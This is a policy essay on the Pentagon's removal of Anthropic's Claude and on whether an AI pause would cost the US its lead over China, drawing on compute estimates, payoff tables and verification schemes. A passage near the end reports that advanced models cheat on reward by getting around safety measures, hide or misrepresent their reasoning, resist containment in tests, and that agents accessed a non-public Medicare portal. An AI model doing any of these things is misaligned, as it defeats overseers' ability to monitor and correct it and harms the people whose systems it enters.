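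Anthropic sold Claude to the department with limits on its use. Pentagon officials say the company first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which months of talks reduced to two. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. These limits conflicted with Hegseth's new "any lawful use" term. The conflict mattered a great deal on classified networks but hardly mattered for unclassified work, as a source told Axios in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), because tasks like making slides don't involve developing autonomous weapons.

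Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth argued that Raytheon does not dictate how the military may use its missiles. He had a point, because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The comparison is weaker technically, because a missile does one thing, while a language model can fail in ways that its developer may understand better than its buyer. A source told CBS News that Claude was not reliable enough to make final targeting decisions without human judgment.

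Amodei refused, and on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers influenced by foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he allowed six months to switch to another provider. The ban soon narrowed, as Amodei said that the formal notice applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, Fortune (2026) reported.

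The order to remove Claude came from Davies, who held Sherman's former post of CIO. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, but Davies moved the deadline to September 2 in a March 6 memo and to September 29 in an April 2 memo, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The April memo also dropped the earlier phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

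The Air Force set an earlier deadline for its own contractors. On July 9 its research laboratory told them to search their systems for Anthropic products, report what they found by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. The search was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know that a program it licenses sends requests to Claude.

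About a month later, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by", suspending its instruction to remove Anthropic products, although this could change again depending on the lawsuits. The department never suspended its own ban. The Times, which had seen the message, quoted a Pentagon official who called the Air Force's change temporary and said the department-wide order to remove Anthropic was "absolute".

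The department also made an exception for Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, kept using it on an "experimental" basis to test military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. A former official told the Times that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Stanley used the same phrase in September to reject calls for an AI slowdown.

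### How the dispute stands

Officials' accounts of their progress in removing Claude differ slightly. In August they told the Times that close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used Claude's government version had switched to other models. On September 10 Michael put the share at about 90 percent, though he said Maven had switched months earlier. By October 5 the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC story summarized in Korean in Jeong's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

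Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael had championed the break with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells the system, so neither was likely to criticize the replacement. Later that month, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate one.

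Two courts have reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the department may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under a different law, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

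On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, supported the request and warned that the ruling threatens every defense contractor. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

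### Dependence on a few companies

Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because any developer might fall behind. The department now uses models from at least three developers. Some smaller companies have gained too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes defense startups suddenly getting calls from generals.

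Replacing Claude took about seven months, even with Defense Secretary Hegseth's full backing, and the military kept using it in the Iran campaign after he had banned it. The switch was possible because OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had comparable models to sell.

Palantir would be harder to replace. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded Maven's development but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The military can replace the language model inside Maven and keep the data, the map and the users' habits, but leaving Palantir could mean rebuilding all of them. Toh and Mullins want the government to regain the ability to build and maintain key parts of its AI systems, starting with the data, and accept that this will cost more at first. AI Arsenal partly serves that goal by giving the department its own computing power. It might also reduce the physical risk of relying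 on commercial sites. Stanley said that early in the Iran campaign, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Having several suppliers protects the department if one leaves or falls behind, but would help much less if they all slowed down together. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI called for a slower pace. These were the same four companies that had won the department's contracts the year before.

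## Whether a pause would cost the United States its lead

Sherman made his case against the pause in a few sentences at each conference, and he left some steps out. With those filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. If the United States stopped, its rivals would not.
2. A six-month halt would then cost the United States its lead in AI.
3. That lead matters militarily.
4. Losing it would do more harm than the pause would do good.

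Sherman argued for the first and Martell for the second. In the published accounts, neither man defended the other two, which a Pentagon audience would probably have accepted. The conclusion needs all four, because even if rivals would certainly have carried on, a pause might have left the United States ahead, lost it a lead of little military use, or improved safety enough to justify the loss. Russia had no developer close to the frontier in 2023, so the relevant lead is the one over China.

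### Martell's forecast and the Institute's reply

Martell told his audience to "think about six months ago", then predicted that the country would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months, DefenseScoop reported. Six months before that keynote, in early November 2022, ChatGPT had not been released. The comparison conveyed well how fast the field was moving, but it showed only how far the leaders had come. His forecast also depended on how far behind the followers were and how much they could catch up in six months, and he gave no figure for either.

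The Future of Life Institute dealt with the worry in one sentence of its FAQ, which says that a six-month pause is "not long enough" for others to catch up. It gave no figures either. Both sides were making a claim about the same subtraction:

lead after the pause = L − s × p

L is the lead at the start, in months, and p is the length of the pause. The follower's speed, s, is a fraction of the leader's former pace. At s = 1, the follower advances as much each month as the leader used to, and at s = 0.4 it advances 40 percent as much. Three cases with a six-month pause show how much depends on the inputs:

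| Lead at the start (L) | Follower's speed (s) | Lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 | −3 months |
| 3 months | 0.4 | 0.6 months |

With a twelve-month lead, half the lead survives a six-month pause even if the follower moves at full speed, so the Institute is right. Martell is right if the lead is three months, because the same follower draws level halfway through the pause and finishes three months ahead. If the follower moves at only 0.4 of the leader's old pace, the leader keeps about 18 days of its three-month lead. At half the old pace (s = 0.5), the two finish level, and a faster follower finishes ahead.

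L is hard to measure. Strictly, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can observe in advance. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Published figures nearly always give the backward-looking gap, since it can be calculated from release dates and test scores alone, and L in the formula is also the backward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal when s is 1. When s is lower, the backward-looking gap understates the lead. For example, the slow follower in the table's last row would need a month and a half to cover the remaining 0.6 months.

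The formula also assumes that the leader makes no progress during a pause, but the pause letter did not ask for that. American labs could have kept studying their existing models, improving their methods and buying chips, and then restarted with a larger training run than they would otherwise have managed. The formula therefore probably overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose, unless someone steals a model, which can erase a lead in a day with or without a pause.

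### Why the follower might slow down

An AI developer that is behind has advantages that disappear once it catches up. It can see which ideas worked and skip the ones that failed. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and talent can make up for a shortage of chips. The shortage is severe. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

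Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been trying to match models that already existed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found that Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024, and by then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4o. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4o, with scores 1.4 points apart.

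How much of this is copying is disputed. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, attributes the strength of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, to good work on data, algorithms and training environments. It says distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". If so, Moonshot would not slow down much without American models to distill. But the newsletter also describes Moonshot as scaling up "known areas", and a leading developer has to find out for itself which areas are worth scaling.

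*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives figures that help estimate s. Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, he thinks the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. A Chinese lab with no one to imitate would therefore move at about 0.53 times the American pace. With that value and a three-month lead, the formula gives a result of almost exactly zero.

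With American labs to imitate, Chinese labs have progressed much faster than 0.53 times the American speed. At half the American speed, they would have fallen about six months further behind every year, and they have not. So s, their speed relative to American labs, is probably near 1 while they are catching up and lower once they have caught up.

That makes both of the three-month cases in the table too simple. The letter left existing models on the market, so a follower three months behind could copy at full speed for the first half of the pause, draw level, and then slow down. If it continued at 0.4 of full speed, it would finish the pause 1.2 months ahead. This is still a loss for the United States, though a smaller one than Martell's forecast suggests. If the follower started twelve months behind, it would have a model to imitate for the whole six months and no reason to slow down.

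Governments can also influence the follower's speed, s. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation, and the American lead holds. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese firms catch up. Anthropic competes with those firms and would benefit from both measures, but its reasoning fits the formula. A government that wanted to pause could first use such measures to reduce s.

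### The gap in spring 2023

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks that hit Chinese developers in the autumn of 2022. In October the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models, and in November ChatGPT appeared. Commentators in China asked why the breakthrough had not happened there. Baidu, the country's main search company, unveiled a rival called Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, two days after GPT-4 was released. The company showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and its share price fell.

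Nine days after Sherman spoke in St. Louis, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) in Foreign Affairs. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. On that estimate, a six-month pause would have left the United States at least a year and a half ahead.

Later measurements suggest a smaller gap. By early 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap in spring 2023 was probably near the top of that range, since Chinese developers took roughly a year to match the original GPT-4.

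Chinese labs were also gaining ground in those years, so an s of 1 may be too low for 2023. By October 2025, open-weight models, the best of them mostly Chinese, were about 3 months behind. If the gap was 14 months in April 2023, Chinese developers covered 41 months' worth of American progress in 30 months, which makes s about 1.4. At that speed, a six-month pause would have shortened the lead by 8.4 months, leaving between five and six. This calculation is rough because it combines two different measures, but the remaining lead allows for some error, so Martell's forecast was probably wrong for the year he made it.

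### The gap in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. A figure of this kind therefore depends a good deal on when it is calculated.

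Three months is at the short end of current estimates, and the gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates the American labs' overall lead at six to nine months.

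These figures do not show a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models by the end of that year, but it did not quite do so. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate could still be right, because a model can catch up in coding or general reasoning and still be months behind at breaking into computers.

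If the United States leads by three months, as Raschka estimates, and China keeps working at full speed, a six-month pause beginning now would put China ahead. If the lead is six to seven months, as Barry estimates, the United States would keep at most one month of it. At the top of Wang's range, it would keep three months. Martell's forecast, which doesn't fit 2023 well, would therefore be reasonable today, and the Institute could no longer dismiss the worry in a sentence.

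Raschka, Barry and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they miss any Chinese model that its developer keeps closed. More importantly, they cover only models that outsiders can test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

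Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached his scores earlier in private. Chinese labs may be holding models back too, but they publish their best work quickly, and there is less sign that they are holding back much. If American labs are holding back more, the real American lead is some months longer than the public one, though nobody outside the companies can tell how many. That lead would also be harder to close, since competitors need access to a model to distill it. If American companies become more cautious about releasing models, the public lead will shrink even while the real one grows.

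### Computing capacity

The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment on its roofs, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They used sales records for Huawei's chips to infer what was probably in the racks.

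Cottier and Bye estimated the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range would be about an eighth. They expect the site to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

Comparing individual sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total, and it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But national estimates also show the United States ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Wang also puts the ratio at seven to one, Parrack puts it at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's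 *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China's total shortfall is smaller because it has chips besides Huawei's.

How a country allocates its chips matters as much as how many it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips. The Inner Mongolia site alone has the equivalent of more than three times that many H100s, which are newer and faster than the chips OpenAI used. A government willing to pool its chips could give one lab a great many of them, an objection that Parrack also considers. So a chip shortage would not stop China from training a strong model during an American pause, although it would limit how many experiments its labs could run and how many copies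 of the finished model they could use.

Parrack considers greater computing power the real American advantage. A lab with several times its rival's computing power can expect to pull ahead again after a pause, even if the rival has caught up. His argument does not apply directly to a six-month halt, because he proposes slowing research while companies keep deploying AI. It also depends on export controls remaining effective. Still, if he is right, Martell's "lose that leadership" could mean a setback of months.

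### From a model to a military system

Sherman and Martell were talking about leadership in AI, but troops deter or defeat an enemy with equipment they have and know how to use. Astral Codex Ten divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and puts weapons systems under applications. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption of models that are good enough.

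Delays in fielding a model can easily cancel out a lead of a few months. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models are three months behind, the Pentagon takes nine months to approve and install a new one, and the Chinese military takes six. Soldiers on both sides would then have equally strong models. Security approval was still slow in 2023, and speeding it up could have gained the department about as much time as a pause would have lost. If the department now really receives new models within days, a lead in models matters more to it than it did when Sherman spoke.

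How quickly the Chinese military fields AI is largely unknown, but some of its purchasing records are public. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defense companies and research institutes still led, but universities and younger private firms with civilian customers won many of the contracts. The same center's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) covers thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. Requests from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), included software to help commanders decide faster, tools to find and track targets, and unmanned vehicles.

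Very little of this involves training a model larger than GPT-4, so the PLA could have kept buying nearly all of it even if China had joined the pause.

When the PLA wants a language model, it does not need the best one in the world, so an American lead does little to stop it from getting one. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run on a closed network without the developer's help. In 2024, researchers linked to the PLA described a military chatbot built on an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model well behind the frontier.

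Tenders are limited evidence. They record what the PLA asked for, which may be very different from what it received or what works in the field, and the most sensitive purchases stay secret. The two Georgetown studies also stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work on their own. The studies show the PLA trying out AI in many places at once, but the contracts are not enough to establish whether it is ahead of or behind American forces in using it.

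The Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven, and the change evidently did not halt Maven. This suggests that a modest difference between models matters less than the system around them.

Cybersecurity is the big exception, because a model that can build attacks is close to being a weapon itself and can be used without a factory, pilot or training exercise. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the code can work out what flaw it repairs. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each.

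A six-month lead in this field also helps with defense, because the leader has half a year to use its own model to find and repair weaknesses before a rival has a model as good. On Barry's figures, a six-month pause would use up nearly all of that time. Sherman, whose office was responsible for the department's cybersecurity, could have made a much stronger case against a pause on this ground than on AI in general, though in 2023 the models were not yet good enough at hacking to make the argument very persuasive.

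A country's lead in AI depends on how many copies of its models it can run as well as how good they are. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. This may overstate the benefit for defense, since one successful attack can do serious damage however many defenders are running elsewhere. But in logistics, intelligence and planning, where the work is large and repetitive, the side with more computing power has an advantage that a six-month pause in training would barely reduce.

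### What six months were meant to buy

The pause proposed in the letter was meant to allow time for shared safety rules and outside audits. In its FAQ, the Institute said its "central hope" was to get racing companies to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It believed that the companies would have liked to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. One danger it had in mind was the use of AI to design biochemical weapons. In a 2022 experiment, researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could also design new weapons of this kind.

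The Institute cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and about seven months after the call for a halt, they met in California to agree on rules for resuming. The field then flourished, and the Institute argues that stepping back can build trust and speed up later progress. The example shows that a halt of about the proposed length can work. But the biologists already knew roughly what precautions to take, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. AI researchers in 2023 had no comparable set of precautions to agree on.

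Judging whether a pause is worthwhile requires comparing how much it would lower the chance of a serious AI accident with how much it would raise the chance of a military setback, and comparing the harm each would do. Neither Sherman nor Martell estimated any of these quantities in the published accounts, and the Institute's FAQ doesn't either. For 2023, both changes in probability look small. The United States would probably have kept its lead, and if Amodei is right that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers, a pause would have left most of the accident risk in place.

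The lead is now short enough for six months to matter, and the safety problem, once a forecast, now appears in the companies' own test results. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to contain in tests.

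Mills describes two causes. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent that reasoning.

Her sources are anonymous, "many" could be a small share of two large workforces, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies support her general account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It had already delayed the start of training one recent model to improve security.

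The report strengthens the case for allowing time for safety work, but it does not show that six months would be enough. Some insiders told Mills that the problem is fixable. Others doubt it and want companies to stop training new models altogether, which is an argument for a much longer halt than the one Sherman rejected. A compromise under discussion is for companies to keep their strongest models internal. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face, which Mills attributes to unreleased models, supports that view.

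Her report also weakens the assumption that, without a pause, progress would continue uninterrupted for six months. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release that have together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company has notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have misbehaved toward them, and those agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might slow the United States little or not at all if it prevented some of these failures. He assumes that slowing down is good for safety and does not test this, but the delays he lists have already happened.

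A model that is too dangerous to release is also of no use to the military. The department could not responsibly connect a system to its networks if the system's own developer could not contain it, even if it was far ahead of China's models. The department therefore needs safety research to field the most advanced models, and some of the months that Sherman counts as lost would have gone into that research.

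Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it, and he says the leading labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. He would use a slower pace to improve their security. The labs would probably need the government's help, and a pause that began without it could leave the models as easy to steal as before.

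## Pausing alone and pausing by agreement

Sherman's first premise, that rivals would keep going if the United States stopped, concerns a unilateral pause, in which one country stops regardless of what the others do. He was probably right about that case. But the premise is little help in judging an agreed pause, in which several rivals stop together and have some way to check on one another. A government that would gladly overtake a rival that had stopped might also accept a pause that applied to both.

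### What China did in 2023

China had little reason to stop in 2023, because its developers were behind and could have used the six months to catch up. But the Chinese government did hold its own companies back. On April 11, between the pause letter and Sherman's speeches, its internet regulator published draft rules requiring a security assessment before a company offered generative AI to the public. Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to everyone until August 31, more than five months after unveiling it.

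That delay held up deployment while training continued, and the regulator cared about political censorship as well as safety. The delay doesn't refute Sherman, since the letter was about training. Still, Beijing made its companies wait while they were losing, so it could accept some delay when it saw a danger to itself.

### Stanley's "unilateral disarmament"

More than three years later, just after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, CDAO Cameron Stanley gave a shorter version of Sherman's answer. Graham quotes him as replying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

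Sherman refused a pause because of what he predicted China and Russia would do. Stanley objected to a kind of policy, and taken literally, his objection is narrower than Sherman's because it covers only disarming alone. In the late 1950s, British campaigners wanted their country to give up nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, and many politicians who opposed them supported arms control treaties. Someone could likewise agree with Stanley's sentence and still want a treaty with China, though he probably was not hinting at one.

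The phrase fits the slowdown proposal poorly. Disarming means giving up weapons one already has, and the executives had not asked the department to give up any model. The former official who used the same words about losing Mythos had a better case, since the National Security Agency was using it. The word "unilateral" fits better. Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal as a coordinated slowdown, but his plan starts with American companies and leaves agreement with authoritarian governments until last. A Pentagon official could reasonably see its early stages as the United States slowing down alone.

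Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reports that President Trump also dismissed the executives' calls. A Chinese official could therefore have made Sherman's argument almost word for word, naming the United States as the country that would not stop.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps distinguish pausing alone from pausing by agreement. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to pause or race. Each cell below uses invented numbers to show the value of the outcome, first to the United States and then to China.

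| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in either case, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Sherman's reasoning fits it well. But the prisoner's dilemma is also the standard case for a binding agreement, because both sides gain if each can hold the other to a pause.

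In the second table, the lone racer gets only 2, because a country that hurries to build a very powerful AI may be unable to control it.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best to pause if it expects the other to pause, though racing is still the best reply to racing. Let p be the probability, in the United States' view, that China will pause. On average, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is therefore the better choice when p is above one half, meaning the United States thinks China is more likely than not to comply. With the payoffs in the first table, pausing is never the better choice, however likely China is to pause.

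Which table fits depends on what leaders believe about losing control of AI. In 2023 Sherman spoke as if the first table applied, and he had some grounds for this because that year's models were weak. The 2026 reports that developers struggle to contain their own models make the second table more plausible. But the two governments may disagree about which applies. If Washington believes the second does and Beijing believes the first does, Washington would be wise to expect Beijing to race.

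Monitoring can also change the first table. Suppose monitors catch a secret race with probability q, early enough for the other side to resume, so that both sides end up with 1. The side that cheats then expects 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it would get by staying honest if q is above one third. The monitors could therefore miss more than half of all violations and cheating would still have a lower expected payoff than honesty.

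This result is sensitive to the size of the prize. If racing alone is worth 100 instead of 4, the monitors have to catch about 98 percent of violations. Someone who believes that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the world permanently should demand almost perfect monitoring, and would naturally share Sherman's pessimism about a global halt.

### How rivalry affects safety

In the tables, each side either races or stops. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. A team with capability c picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

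Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − e)s. Cutting corners pays for the follower when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore afford this much safety and no more:

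s = d / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI is safe only 20 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.4, the figure rises to 50 percent, and at 0.2 the leader can be fully careful.

Both sides of the pause debate can use this result. A larger lead lets the leader be more cautious, which gives Sherman and Amodei a reason to want one. But enmity cancels this benefit, and an American official who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe makes the catastrophe more likely by acting on that belief. More teams can also raise the danger.

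The researchers were surprised to find that information also raises the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average risk is two thirds. The teams take fewer precautions when they can see that the race is close. Inspectors policing a pause should therefore report whether each country is complying and reveal as little as possible about how good its models are.

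The teams in this model race once, cannot negotiate, and suffer either total disaster or none. The model supports the general claim that rivalry makes people careless, but these simplifications make its percentages unreliable as forecasts.

### What would make a global halt impossible

Nextgov paraphrased Sherman as suggesting that a global halt would be virtually impossible and could let adversaries continue their own AI work. Adversaries would also stop in a truly global halt, so he was probably worried that some countries would ignore a halt that all had announced.

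Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, argued in a written statement to a Senate forum on AI that "the mathematical foundations of AI are ubiquitous", that many people now have the skills to build models, and that creativity and profit drive the research. She also thought trying to stop would be a mistake, because China was working hard to overtake the United States in military AI.

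Her reasons are good arguments against a halt to AI research in general, but weaker ones against a halt to the largest training runs, which need advanced chips as well as mathematics and skill. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Her two claims are also in slight tension, because if the forces behind American AI are too strong to stop, an attempted pause would not give China much of an advantage.

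A global halt would be nearly impossible if developers could train dangerous models on a few easily hidden chips, if countries could not check each other without exposing their secrets, or if a major power refused to take part. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even among American firms.

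### How inspectors could check a pause

How easily a developer could hide a training run depends mostly on its size. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40 percent of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would therefore take one chip about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, which with cooling would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as the homes in a small city. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take eight years.

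To begin an agreed pause on runs of that size, each country could declare its large data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors would compare those declarations with the chipmakers' sales records. They would then visit the data centers, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared sites.

A count shows where the chips are, but to learn what they are doing, inspectors could attach devices to the network cables between them. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer chatbot questions can work in small groups. A cap on traffic between groups would therefore make a large training run very slow but leave the chatbots running. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed another method, in which chips save occasional snapshots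 of the model in training. An inspector later reruns a short stretch of the declared work, and if the result doesn't match the next snapshot, the developer has to explain why.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through programs that protect whistleblowers. If a government defeats one layer, another may still detect the violation. They also found that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical tools.

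### Where the checks fail

Counting chips from a distance is imprecise. Cottier and Bye's range for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is about 105,000 chips wide, more than three times the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations. Satellites are good at finding a site that size, but inspectors would have to go inside to confirm what it holds. Smuggled chips and chips made in China could also be missing from the sales records.

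Training has become harder to recognize too. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of building frontier models, a model attempts many tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks much like serving customers from the outside. A limit on traffic between chips would catch less of this work than of conventional training. Developers are also learning to spread a training run across several smaller sites.

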